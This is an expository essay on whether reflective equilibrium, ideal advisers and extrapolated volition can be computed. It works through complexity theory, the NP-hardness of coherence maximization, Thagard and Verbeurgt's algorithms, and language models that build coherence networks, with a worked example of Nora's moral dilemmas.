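# Can Reflective Equilibrium, Ideal Advisers and Extrapolated Volition Be Computed?

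## Idealizing a person's views, and what it means to compute the result

Several theories in ethics tie what is right, or what is good for someone, to the views that person would hold after some improvement, such as gaining full information, having more time to think, or resolving contradictions. An *idealization procedure* is a rule that takes a person's actual beliefs, judgments or preferences and returns the ones the person would have after the improvement. The best-known examples are reflective equilibrium, ideal advisers and extrapolated volition. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether the results of such procedures deserve any authority. A separate question, from the theory of computation, is whether anyone could work out the results.

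Here is an everyday case for the procedures to deal with. Nora's brother has lost his job and asks her for a loan, on condition that she keeps his trouble secret. Nora thinks she ought to lend him the money. She thinks that if she ought to lend it, she ought to keep the secret. Because the savings are half her husband's, she also thinks that if she ought to lend the money, she ought to tell her husband. Finally, she accepts that nobody ought to do two things that exclude each other, as keeping the secret and telling her husband do. These four judgments are inconsistent, though any three of them are consistent.

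*Reflective equilibrium* is a state in which a person's judgments and general principles fit one another after mutual adjustment. John Rawls proposed it as a method for moral philosophy in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a person who begins with considered judgments, which she makes when she is calm, reasonably well informed, and has nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for principles that would explain these judgments, and where the two conflict, she revises whichever she is more willing to give up. For example, Nora might try the principle that spouses keep no secrets from each other, notice that it would make it wrong to keep a friend's medical confidence, and narrow it to secrets about joint money. In the narrow version of the method, she uses principles only to make her initial judgments more orderly. In the wide version, she considers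 every plausible principle and every relevant argument for it, which the encyclopedia entry calls, in its pure form, "an impossibly demanding method".

An *ideal adviser* is a fully informed and fully rational version of a person, whose wishes for the actual person determine what is good for that person. John Harsanyi and Peter Railton both defended such theories. The adviser's wishes for the actual person can differ from what the adviser would want for herself. For example, an ideal Nora already knows whether her brother will repay a loan, so she has no use for his bank statements, but she may still want the actual Nora to ask for them.

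*Extrapolated volition* is what a person or group would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more as they wish to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the idea in this form. The account of it on the discussion site LessWrong starts with a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. The person fetching the juice brings lemonade instead, guessing that the friend would ask for it if she could see the shelf. Extending the same reasoning to larger improvements, such as better self-knowledge or more time for moral arguments, gives a theory of what "right" means.

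### Four questions about a function

Each of these procedures has the form of a function that takes one state of mind and returns another. The account on LessWrong compares this to counting. "Count the apples" is a function from the things on a table to a number, and if there are six apples, its result is six whether or not anyone has counted them. Rightness, on this view, is the result of a much more complicated function. The questions are then whether the function is well defined, computable and tractable, and whether anyone can approximate it if it is intractable.

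A function is well defined if it gives exactly one result for each input. A toy rule that returns the verdicts that conflict with the fewest of a person's judgments can easily fail this condition. Nora faces three yes-or-no questions, so a truth table lists 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of verdicts.

| Lend the money? | Keep the secret? | Tell her husband? | Judgments the row breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
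| yes | yes | yes | secret and telling exclude each other |
| yes | yes | no | if lend, then tell |
| yes | no | yes | if lend, then keep secret |
| yes | no | no | if lend, then keep secret; if lend, then tell |
| no | yes | yes | lend; secret and telling exclude each other |
| no | yes | no | lend |
| no | no | yes | lend |
| no | no | no | lend |

No row respects all four judgments, so they are inconsistent. Six rows break only one judgment, and those six split evenly on every question. The toy rule therefore produces a six-way tie and gives Nora no advice. Weighting the judgments would help. If she holds the judgment about secrecy less firmly than the others, the single best row is the one in which she lends the money and tells her husband.

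The philosophical procedures leave other things unspecified besides how to break ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records disagreement over whether a person's initial judgments keep any priority over later ones, and over whether the process should include judgments she has little confidence in. Each set of answers defines a different function, so "reflective equilibrium" names a family of functions. Extrapolated volition also needs a way to tell valid arguments from things that merely change minds. The LessWrong account gives the example of rotating spiral patterns that might "hack" a human brain.

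A function is *computable* if some program always halts with the right answer, however long it takes. On the LessWrong account, what is right for a given person at a given moment is a fixed "logical constant". Any single fixed answer is computable, because some program prints it, even if nobody can tell which program that is. So computability is a real question only for the whole rule, which has to give the right answer for every state of mind it might receive as input.

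A problem is *tractable* if a program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input size n, such as n² or n³. When finding an exact answer is intractable, finding an approximate one may still be tractable, but "approximate" has two meanings. A *score approximation* reaches a stated fraction of the best possible score. A *verdict approximation* agrees with an optimal solution on most of the individual questions. Two solutions with the same score can disagree on every question, as the top and bottom rows of Nora's table do.

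### From the truth table to NP

A program can determine whether any finite list of yes-or-no judgments is consistent by filling in a truth table, which always comes to an end, so the problem is *decidable*. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) explains that a problem is undecidable if there is a proof that no algorithm solves it. Alan Turing gave the standard example in 1936, when he showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program eventually halts.

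The consistency of moral principles can be hard to check once they contain the words "every" and "some". Suppose someone believes that for every act there is a better one, that no act is better than itself, and that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. These beliefs are consistent, but they can all be true only if there are infinitely many acts. A program that looked for a finite set of acts that satisfies them would search forever. Turing and Alonzo Church proved independently that no program can decide consistency for the full logic of "every" and "some".

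Even where the truth table works, each new question doubles its size, so n questions give 2^n rows. Stenseke illustrates this growth with the task of finding the tastiest mixture at a salad bar. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 salads, and tasting one a second would take about 34 years. At a billion salads a second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days, 60 would take about 37 years (Stenseke mistakenly gives 37 billion), and 100 would take some 40 trillion years. Tasting the ingredients one by one does not help, because sun-dried tomato and pineapple are each delicious alone but terrible together. Similarly, checking Nora's judgments three at a time would not reveal the conflict.

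Nora doesn't need the table. Lending would require her both to keep the secret and to tell her husband, and she can't do both, so she can't consistently lend. This shortcut works because each of her judgments can be written as a choice between at most two alternatives; "if lend, then tell" is equivalent to "don't lend, or tell". For such lists, a program can try a verdict, follow everything it forces, switch to the opposite verdict if it finds a clash, and never reopen a question it has settled. The number of steps is polynomial in the length of the list, which puts the problem in the class *P*.

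The shortcut breaks down when judgments have three alternatives, as in "Nora ought to lend the money, or find her brother work, or tell him frankly that she won't help." Striking out one alternative still leaves a choice, and the choices multiply. Deciding whether such judgments are consistent is the problem 3-SAT, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it. But a program can easily check a proposed answer. With 100 questions and 400 such judgments, testing any one row takes at most 1,200 look-ups. The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Here that evidence is a row that satisfies every judgment, but nobody knows of evidence for inconsistency that is always so short.

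A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The usual way to prove this is a *reduction*, a quick translation of a problem already known to be NP-hard into the new one. For example, it is NP-hard to decide whether wedding guests can be seated at three tables when some pairs must sit apart. This problem can be translated into consistency checking with one statement for each guest, "she sits at table 1, or table 2, or table 3", and three for each feuding pair, "they are not both at table 1" and likewise for the other two tables. Twenty guests and thirty feuds become 110 statements about 60 yes-or-no questions. The statements are consistent exactly when a seating plan exists, so a fast way to check consistency would also be a fast way to decide whether a plan exists. The translation has to go in this direction, because translating consistency checking into a harder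 problem would not show that consistency checking is hard.

### Problems above NP

Idealization often requires more than finding one good row. The toy rule requires finding the largest number of a person's judgments that can stand together. A program that can consult a perfect solver for NP questions can find this number by binary search. It first checks whether at least half the judgments can stand together, then raises or lowers the threshold, halving the range each time. For 1,000 judgments, ten queries are enough, and one more determines whether some best set of verdicts has Nora lending the money. *Theta-2* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with logarithmically many NP queries.

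Uncertainty about facts can move a problem into a higher complexity class. Suppose Nora's first judgment were that she ought to lend if her brother will repay. She might want to know whether she has a consistent set of verdicts whichever way the facts turn out. She doesn't, because she can decline if he won't repay, but the old conflict returns if he will. One unknown yes-or-no fact gives two cases to examine, while 40 give about a trillion. Each case requires its own search through the verdicts, since finding a consistent set for one is no evidence that the next has one. Questions of the form "for every way the facts could turn out, is there a consistent set of verdicts?" belong to the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of problem classes above NP.

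*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. One example is whether a person who holds 100 yes-or-no views, and revises them step by step by a fixed, simple rule, ever reaches a *fixed point*, a state that the rule leaves unchanged. She has only 2^100 possible states, so if she has not settled after that many steps, she is repeating earlier states and never will. A program can follow her with little more than 200 bits of working memory, 100 for her current views and about as many for a counter, but it may need 2^100 steps to finish. PSPACE contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, which contains Theta-2, NP and P.

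### Worst cases and small parameters

All of these classes concern the worst case. Saying that consistency checking is NP-hard describes how the effort grows with the length of the list, for the hardest lists of each length. A particular person's views may not be among them. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, points out in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems (those that are NP-hard and themselves in NP). He treats a hardness proof as a reason to try other approaches, whereas older textbooks presented it as permission to give up.

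One of those approaches is to look for a feature of the input that is small. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, gives the standard definition. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if a program can solve it in f(k) × N^c steps, where N is the length of the input, k is some chosen feature of it, c is a constant and f is any computable function. Any explosive growth in the number of steps then depends only on k. The truth table already qualifies if k is the number of questions. Someone with 5,000 judgments about 15 questions needs 32,768 rows and about 164 million checks, which a laptop can do quickly.

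Suppose 1,000 judgments conflict only in pairs, and we want to remove every conflict by dropping at most ten judgments. Computer scientists call this problem Vertex Cover. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose ten judgments, but a program doesn't have to check them all. At least one judgment in each conflicting pair must be dropped, so the program can pick a conflict, try dropping each of the two judgments in turn, and repeat with the conflicts that remain. After ten rounds it has followed at most 2^10 = 1,024 branches.

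A similar-sounding problem, *Clique*, is to find k items of which every two are connected, for instance ten judgments that all support one another. Simple enumeration takes around n^k steps for n items, and most researchers assume that *Clique* has no fixed-parameter algorithm. This assumption is written FPT ≠ W[1], and Molter describes its role in this branch of the subject as "analogous to P ≠ NP".

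### What a hardness result assumes

A reduction proving that a problem is NP-hard holds whether or not P = NP. Concluding that the problem is intractable also requires assuming that P ≠ NP, which is still an open question as of December 2026. If P = NP, then every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including those in Theta-2, is in P, and a proof that an idealization procedure belongs to the hierarchy would no longer be a reason to think it intractable.

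Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from two years earlier that lists reasons to believe P ≠ NP. Many people have looked for a fast satisfiability algorithm and failed. More persuasively, such an algorithm would give fast solutions to every problem in NP. The draft then discusses two finer conjectures, one about finding three numbers that sum to zero and one about shortest routes in a network. These were also supported by a record of failed attempts, but no theorem tied them to a class as broad as NP. Both were refuted in October 2026. Decades of failure are evidently weaker evidence than they seemed, so the case for P ≠ NP now has to rely more on the fact that a fast satisfiability algorithm would solve all of NP.

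P ≠ NP has also gained some indirect support. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, its analogue for circuits that only add and multiply. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers have thought of VP ≠ VNP as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. P versus NP itself was still open five days later, when Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, wrote about what would follow if AI solved it.

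P ≠ NP would rule out only polynomial-time algorithms. It would still allow a method that checks n questions for consistency in 2^√n steps. For 100 questions, that is 1,024 steps, while the truth table has about 10^30 rows. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a conjecture that would also rule out such a method, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH). Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

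The exponential time hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and the result has a machine-checked proof in Lean. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that uses only elementary methods.

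The improvement is real but makes no noticeable difference at any size that matters to a person. Fortnow's summary in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives OpenAI's exponent as a constant times n log log n / √(log n). Even with that constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent is still half of n when n is 2^256, a number with 78 digits. The actual constants are far less favourable. According to Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid gains anything below about 2^6000 variables. The method also does not extend to NP as a whole. According to Computational Complexity, it gives nothing new for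 the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables.

Many finer lower bounds, however, did assume ETH. One was that finding a clique of size k cannot take much less than n^k steps, even allowing an extra factor that depends only on k. These bounds may still be true, but the argument for them no longer holds. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recover many of them, with slightly smaller exponents, from the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms do not contradict that claim, which would still rule out a running time of 2^√n. Molter recovers other bounds from the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. A result about idealization that relied on ETH for a particular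 running time therefore needs restating under one of these assumptions, but a result that relied on NP-hardness does not.

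## Coherence as satisfying the most constraints

The toy rule gave Nora a six-way tie because it only counted how many of her judgments a set of verdicts broke. A richer rule would also depend on which of her views support each other, and how strongly. The best-known rule of this kind comes from the philosopher Paul Thagard and the computer scientist Karsten Verbeurgt. Their 1997 paper, *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, defines coherence precisely enough for a program to maximize it. They intend the definition to cover science, law and perception as well as ethics.

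A coherence problem starts with a finite set of *elements*, such as propositions, principles or goals. Some pairs of elements have a constraint between them, with a weight for its strength. A *positive constraint* links two elements that fit together, for example because one explains the other. Accepting both satisfies it, and so does rejecting both. A *negative constraint* links two elements that clash, and the only way to satisfy it is to accept one and reject the other. The problem is to divide the elements into an accepted set A and a rejected set R with the highest possible score:

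score(A, R) = weight of the positive constraints with both ends in the same set + weight of the negative constraints with their ends in different sets

It is often impossible to satisfy every constraint, so even the best division may violate some.

Thagard and Verbeurgt apply this to reflective equilibrium by taking a person's principles and judgments as the elements. A positive constraint links a principle to each judgment it justifies, and a negative constraint links views that conflict. Wide reflective equilibrium adds the person's beliefs about human nature and other facts as elements. The definition treats principles and judgments alike, whereas later formal models separate a person's theory from her commitments.

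Constraints between pairs cannot express every conflict. Nora's four judgments about the loan are inconsistent only when taken together, so there is no negative constraint between any two of them. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge this limit in a note.

### Nora's promises

Suppose Nora is also unsure about promises, and has five views:

- P: always keep promises.
- W: do whatever helps people most.
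- a: keep the promise she made to her grandmother on her deathbed.
- b: break a promise to meet a friend for lunch if that would save a child.
- E: never abandon someone who depends on you completely.

E is a considered judgment, and she is sure enough of it to accept it whatever she decides about the rest. E supports both a and b, since her grandmother and the child both depend on her.

| Constraint | Kind | Weight | If Nora accepts E, W and b only |
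|---|---|---|---|
| P–a | positive | 3 | satisfied (rejects both) |
| W–b | positive | 4 | satisfied |
| E–a | positive | 3 | violated |
| E–b | positive | 5 | satisfied |
| P–b | negative | 4 | satisfied |
| W–a | negative | 2 | satisfied |
| P–W | negative | 1 | satisfied |

With E fixed, there are 2^4 = 16 divisions to compare. The best one accepts W and b and rejects P and a. It scores 19 out of a possible 22, and the next-best score is 17.

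So Nora should break her promise to her grandmother, largely because of the lunch case. The judgment that she should save the child has strong support, which counts heavily against P. Once she has rejected P and accepted W, accepting that she should keep the deathbed promise would satisfy constraints worth 3, while rejecting it satisfies constraints worth 5.

Three of those five points are suspicious because Nora earns them by rejecting both P and a, which satisfies the constraint between them. Giving up the principle that she should *always* keep promises doesn't give her a reason to break this one. If rejecting both ends of a positive constraint earned nothing, the best division would accept W, a and b, and Nora would keep her promise to her grandmother. The verdict therefore depends on counting joint rejection as satisfying a positive constraint, which makes more sense for some kinds of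 support than for others.

### Why the best division is hard to find

Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that maximizing coherence is NP-hard by a reduction from MAX CUT, which is itself NP-hard. MAX CUT can be pictured as a host dividing guests between two rooms. Each pair of enemies has a number for how much they dislike each other, and the host wants the total dislike between people in different rooms to be as large as possible. In the matching coherence problem, each guest is an element and each dislike is a negative constraint of the same weight. Putting two enemies in different rooms corresponds to accepting one and rejecting the other, which satisfies the constraint, so every division has the same score in both problems. A fast method for maximizing coherence would therefore solve MAX CUT quickly too.

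In her doctoral thesis, *Tractable Cognition*, van Rooij (2003) corrects a detail of the original proof, which set the target score for coherence at twice the target for MAX CUT when the two should be equal. She also notes that the problem remains NP-hard when every constraint has weight 1, so the difficulty does not come from finely graded weights.

Nora may only want to know whether some best division keeps the deathbed promise. Van Rooij points out that the NP-hardness proof does not directly cover questions about a single element, and she leaves their difficulty open. But they cannot be much easier. A program that could answer them quickly, even with some other verdicts already fixed, could also find a complete best division quickly by settling the elements one at a time and keeping each answer fixed for the rest.

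### Five algorithms

*Exhaustive search* scores every division and picks the best. It is the only one of Thagard and Verbeurgt's five algorithms that always finds the best division, but, like the truth table, it is infeasible for 100 elements.

The *incremental algorithm* takes the elements in an arbitrary order. It accepts an element if, given the verdicts so far, accepting it would add more satisfied weight than rejecting it, and otherwise rejects it. This is fast, but the result depends on the order. If Nora considers the lunch promise, P, W and the deathbed promise, in that order, she reaches the best division. If she instead starts with the deathbed promise and ends with the lunch promise, she accepts P and a, for a score of 17. Thagard and Verbeurgt do not recommend the method, though they suspect that people with limited attention often reason this way.

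The *connectionist algorithm* turns the problem into a small neural network. Each element becomes a unit with an activation between −1 and 1. Positive constraints become links through which units raise each other's activation, and negative constraints become links through which they lower it. All the units start at a small value such as 0.01 and then change together in repeated cycles. In each cycle, a unit's net input is the sum of its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the weight of the link. One of the standard update rules is

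new activation = 0.95 × old activation + net input × (distance from the old activation to the limit)

where the limit is 1 if the net input is positive and −1 if it is negative. When the activations stop changing, the algorithm accepts the elements whose units are above zero.

The network does not always find the best division, even for five elements. If we hold E's activation at 1 and divide all of Nora's weights by 10 to get the link strengths, it settles on the best division. Dividing by 100 instead doesn't change which division is best, but the deathbed promise ends up at about 0.24, so the algorithm accepts W, a and b, which scores 17. With weaker links, P and W settle at only about −0.28 and 0.30 while E stays at 1, so their combined opposition to a cancels only about half of E's support for it.

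The *greedy algorithm* starts from a random division. It calculates how much the score would change if each element switched sides on its own, makes the switch that raises the score most, and repeats until no switch raises it. With E fixed, ten of Nora's 16 possible starting points lead to the best division. The other six lead to accepting P and a, where switching any one element lowers the score.

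The last algorithm uses *semidefinite programming*, a generalization of linear programming. It gives each element an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction in a space of many dimensions. If the angle between two arrows is θ, a positive constraint of weight w between them adds w(1 + cos θ)/2 to the score, and a negative one adds w(1 − cos θ)/2. When all the arrows lie along a single line, these formulas give the ordinary score. The best arrangement of arrows therefore scores at least as much as the best division, and a program can approximate it to any desired precision in polynomial time. The program then cuts the space in half with a random plane through the origin. Elements with arrows on one side form one set, and the rest form the other.

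On average, this method finds a division that achieves at least 0.878 of the best possible score. A random plane separates two arrows at angle θ with probability θ/π. The worst case for a negative constraint is an angle of about 134 degrees, where the plane separates the arrows 74.2% of the time but the arrows' score is 84.5% of the constraint's weight. The ratio is 0.878, and positive constraints have the same worst ratio at about 46 degrees. Michel Goemans and David Williamson found the method for MAX CUT in 1994, when the best previous guarantee was 0.5, and Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that it carries over to coherence. A single random plane can do worse than the average, so in practice one would try several and keep the best result.

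The connectionist algorithm has no such guarantee, but it did well in tests. Thagard's program ECHO, which evaluates competing explanations, has handled more than a dozen cases from the history of science and the law, some with over 150 propositions. Every ECHO network settled in fewer than 200 cycles. So did the networks of ARCS, a program that retrieves analogies, although some had over 400 units and 10,000 links. Given a description of *West Side Story* and a database of 25 Shakespeare plays, ARCS retrieved *Romeo and Juliet*. On the examples Thagard and Verbeurgt tried, the greedy and semidefinite algorithms gave the same results as the connectionist programs for explanation and planning, apart from ties.

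This agreement is encouraging, but three methods can agree on a division that is not the best. Researchers also built the test cases by hand, mostly from disputes with a clear winner, and any method is likely to do well on a network in which one side has much more support.

### Networks that do not settle

A network may never stop changing. For example, suppose two incompatible elements are represented by units that are each either on or off. If both start on and update together, each switches the other off. Then, because a negative constraint favours opposite verdicts, each switches the other back on, and the cycle repeats forever. John Hopfield showed in 1982 that a network with symmetric links always reaches a stable state if its units update one at a time. Switching any single unit would not improve that state.

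Reaching that state can still take a very long time. If the weights are whole numbers, every switch raises the score by at least 1, so a search through Nora's network ends after at most 22 switches. But a weight with 100 digits is easy to write down, and a search that gained 1 point per switch could then take about 10^100 switches to finish. In 1991 Alejandro Schäffer and Mihalis Yannakakis proved that finding a stable state of such a network is *PLS-complete*. PLS, short for polynomial local search, contains problems in which a program can quickly find and make a small improvement to a solution, if there is one, but may need a huge number of improvements before it finishes. A polynomial-time method for finding stable states, even one that didn't work by switching, would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in PLS.

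So even a modest version of the ideal, in which Nora only has to reach a state that no single change of mind would improve, may be intractable in the worst case. But I doubt that anyone's convictions come in 10^100 grades of strength.

 With 1,000 constraints weighted from 1 to 10, the search needs at most 10,000 switches.

### Does a heuristic compute coherence?

Van Rooij and Wright, in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, object to using these algorithms to explain human reasoning. If people reason by maximizing coherence, and maximizing coherence is intractable, then either the theory misdescribes what people do, or the problems people face have some special property that makes them easy, which the theory should specify. Thagard and Verbeurgt offer heuristics instead, but a heuristic that sometimes returns a division other than the most coherent one computes a different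 function. If Nora works through her views in the order that leads her to accept P and a, she does not maximize coherence, so a theory cannot consistently claim both that she reasons this way and that she maximizes coherence.

This is a good objection to a theory of how people think, but a weaker one to a theory of idealization, which does not have to claim that anyone computes the best division. The best division could be the standard, and the heuristics could be fallible ways of estimating it. A heuristic's answer would then count only as an estimate of the best division. The 0.878 guarantee applies to the total score, so a division that meets it can still get individual verdicts wrong.

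Some problems are still easy, and van Rooij's thesis identifies several kinds. The simplest are networks in which every constraint can be satisfied. As in the loan question, a program can accept any one element and work out everything that this forces. If it never meets a clash, it has found a best division. In Nora's network it meets one almost immediately, because accepting E requires accepting a and b, but a requires accepting P and b requires rejecting it. Van Rooij concludes that maximizing coherence is difficult only for people whose beliefs are inconsistent in this sense, though these are the people who most need a procedure for improving their views.

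Coherence is easier to compute in networks with few conflicts. Suppose only 15 of Nora's 1,000 views have negative constraints. A program can try all 2^15 = 32,768 ways of accepting or rejecting those 15. For each one, the remaining views have only positive constraints, and the program must separate accepted views from rejected ones while violating as little weight as possible. This is the MIN CUT problem, which can be solved in polynomial time. Computing coherence is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the number of views involved in conflicts. Whether real moral views have so few conflicts is an empirical question. A principle as general as W probably conflicts with many judgments.

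Van Rooij also shows that the problem is easy if the target score is low, but this result is less useful because a person with thousands of views would want a high score.

### The reversed division

Van Rooij and Wright have another objection, which would apply even with unlimited computing power. Reversing every verdict in a division leaves its score unchanged, because it doesn't change which elements are on the same side as each other. If E were not fixed, Nora could accept P and a, reject W, b and E, and still score 19. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025), in the textbook chapter *Coherence*, give the example of someone who flips all her beliefs at once and comes to think that the Moon is made of cheese, yet is exactly as coherent as before.

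Thagard and Verbeurgt answer by giving some elements priority. In science, these are the results of observation and experiment. A *foundational* coherence problem requires accepting the privileged elements, as Nora does with E. A *discriminating* one only adds a bonus for accepting them, so strong enough opposition can still overturn them. Even a bonus of 1 for E would break Nora's tie, by 20 to 19. Thagard and Verbeurgt say that every coherence theory with a working program so far has been discriminating, so the objection applies more to their bare definition than to the programs.

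Privileging some elements does not make the problem tractable. Van Rooij notes that both versions include the original problem as the special case with no privileged elements, so both are NP-hard.

  

Privileging some elements also does not always remove the symmetry. If a group of Nora's views has no direct or indirect connection to a privileged element, she can still swap which views in that group she accepts and which she rejects without losing any coherence.

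Ethics also raises the question of what deserves priority. Observations have some claim to it because the world helps to cause them. Thagard and Verbeurgt admit that the problem is "even more serious for ethical justification", and they hope that moral views can gain some objectivity from the factual beliefs connected to them. In Nora's case, only a moral judgment, E, has priority, which gives someone who doubts E no reason to accept the division that follows from it.

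### Language models that draw the network

All of this assumes somebody has already drawn the network. Until recently, researchers nearly always drew it by hand, which left them free to choose constraints that gave the answer they expected. Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, tested whether language models could draw the network instead.

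To measure accuracy, the researchers needed texts for which the right network was known, so they generated 76 random networks of 5 to 23 propositions and then wrote sentences to fit each one. For example, "the living room is hot" conflicts with "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold", and neither is connected to a sentence about the bedroom. Half of the networks were sparse, with constraints between roughly a fifth of the pairs of propositions, and half were dense, with constraints between nearly three quarters. Nine models each received a network's sentences in a single prompt and had to return the network. The score, F1, is 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

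| Model | Sparse networks | Dense networks |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| o1-mini | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Sky-T1 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored about 0.9 on the sparse networks and 0.6 on the dense ones, while the small model Phi-4 scored around 0.4 on both. Adding numerical uncertainty to the sentences made little difference. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But the sentences were artificially clear. The test also measured how accurate the network was, not whether it led to the right division, and a single wrong constraint can change the division a great deal or not at all.

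Huntsman and Thomas also compared ChatGPT 4 with Thagard himself. In 1988 the captain of the USS *Vincennes* had to judge whether an approaching aircraft was an Iranian fighter or an airliner, and in 1992 Thagard represented that decision as a network of 21 propositions and 36 constraints. ChatGPT 4 rated the consistency of each linked pair ten times. Huntsman and Thomas examined the four largest disagreements, preferred the model's rating in every case, and called its performance superhuman. That conclusion is too strong, because it rests on four pairs that they judged themselves. Huntsman later explained that in two of the four, Thagard had recognized the propositions as consistent but marked them inconsistent for technical reasons.

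*Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (Huntsman, 2025) applies the method to real disputes. A language model extracts the main propositions from a transcript, and a model then builds the network several times. Huntsman combines the versions, usually by taking the median weight for each pair of propositions, and a conventional program finds the best division. The first case was the argument between Donald Trump, J. D. Vance and Volodymyr Zelenskyy in the Oval Office on 28 February 2025. GPT-4o extracted the propositions, which numbered 19 after editing, and o3-mini built the network five times. Six of the propositions concerned how to end the war in Ukraine, and there were only 32 ways to divide those six.

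The best division put three propositions in favour of diplomacy and an early ceasefire on one side, and three about Russia's record of breaking agreements, including the claim that a ceasefire without guarantees is meaningless, on the other. It scored 1.5 on Huntsman's scale, which differs from Thagard and Verbeurgt's only by a constant, and the runner-up scored 0.5. The calculation did not determine which side to accept. Huntsman chose by giving priority to the proposition that Russia has occupied Ukrainian territory since 2014 and has consistently broken agreements, on the grounds that it was the only one of the six that was not speculative. Giving priority to a proposition on the other side would have reversed which propositions were accepted and which were rejected.

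In the other cases, Huntsman compares the division with what is known about the dispute. For 14 propositions from the courtroom play *Inherit the Wind*, the best division separated the two lawyers' claims exactly. For 22 propositions from the oral argument in *Brown v. Board of Education*, it grouped three of the losing lawyer's statements with the case against segregation, a grouping Huntsman takes to mirror the court's reasoning. A network of 20 propositions from Thucydides' Melian Dialogue had more than one best division. These results are suggestive, but Huntsman interpreted them knowing how each dispute ended, and the models' training data very likely included material about *Brown*.

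NP-hardness did not limit any of these experiments. A network of 23 propositions has about 4.2 million divisions, counting each division and its reverse as one, and a computer can check them all. At this size, the difficult steps are deciding which propositions to include, how strongly they support or oppose each other, and which deserve priority.

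## Reflective equilibrium as step-by-step adjustment

Thagard and Verbeurgt's score doesn't depend on what Nora believed at the start, but in most descriptions of reflective equilibrium, a person starts with their existing beliefs and revises them step by step. The idea comes from Nelson Goodman, who applied it to the rules of logic in 1955. *Virtuously Circular* (Freivogel 2023) traces it to a passage where Goodman says we change a rule if it licenses an inference we can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we want to keep. Goodman doesn't say how to choose when we are reluctant to do either, and a program would need instructions for that case.

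*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) supplies the missing rules. Its model scores how good a state of mind is and gives a procedure for improving that state one step at a time.

### Commitments, theory and score

The model starts with a *sentence pool*, a fixed list of sentences about one topic together with their negations. A list of valid *arguments* records which sentences follow from which. A person's *commitments*, C, are the sentences she accepts. She may have no view on some sentences, and her commitments may conflict, but she can't accept both a sentence and its negation. Her *theory*, T, is a set of sentences from the same pool, called principles. The theory must be fully consistent, meaning that someone could accept all its principles and take a side on every other sentence in the pool without violating any argument.

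The *achievement function* gives each pair of commitments and theory a score:

Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F

The weights αA, αS and αF add up to 1. A, S and F each have the form 1 − x², where x is a shortfall, so a perfect score is 1. If the pool has n sentences, not counting negations, the shortfalls are as follows.

- *Account* (A) measures how well the theory fits the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1, and each sentence that the theory implies but she has no view on adds 0.3. The shortfall is the total divided by n.
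- *Systematicity* (S) rewards theories that imply a lot with few principles. The shortfall is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles themselves. A theory with a single principle always scores 1.
- *Faithfulness* (F) compares her commitments with the ones she started with. The shortfall is the number of initial commitments she has dropped or reversed, divided by n. New commitments cost nothing.

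The person alternates between two steps. She first keeps her commitments fixed and adopts the theory with the highest Z. She then keeps that theory fixed and adopts the commitments with the highest Z. If her current choice is among the best, she keeps it, and otherwise she breaks ties at random. She stops when neither step changes anything.

### Nora's promises again

Beisbart and colleagues test the model on a small network of seven abstract sentences. Nora's views about promises happen to fit it. The sentences are the two principles from before, P (always keep promises) and W (do whatever helps people most), and five judgments:

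- a: keep the deathbed promise to her grandmother, though breaking it would help people more.
- b: break the promise to meet a friend for lunch, to save a child.
- c: visit a sick friend as promised, which is also the most helpful thing she could do.
- d: keep a promise that makes no difference to anyone.
- h: help a stranger she has promised nothing, when that would do the most good.

P implies a, c, d and the negation of b. W implies b, c, h and the negation of a. So P and W can't both be true.

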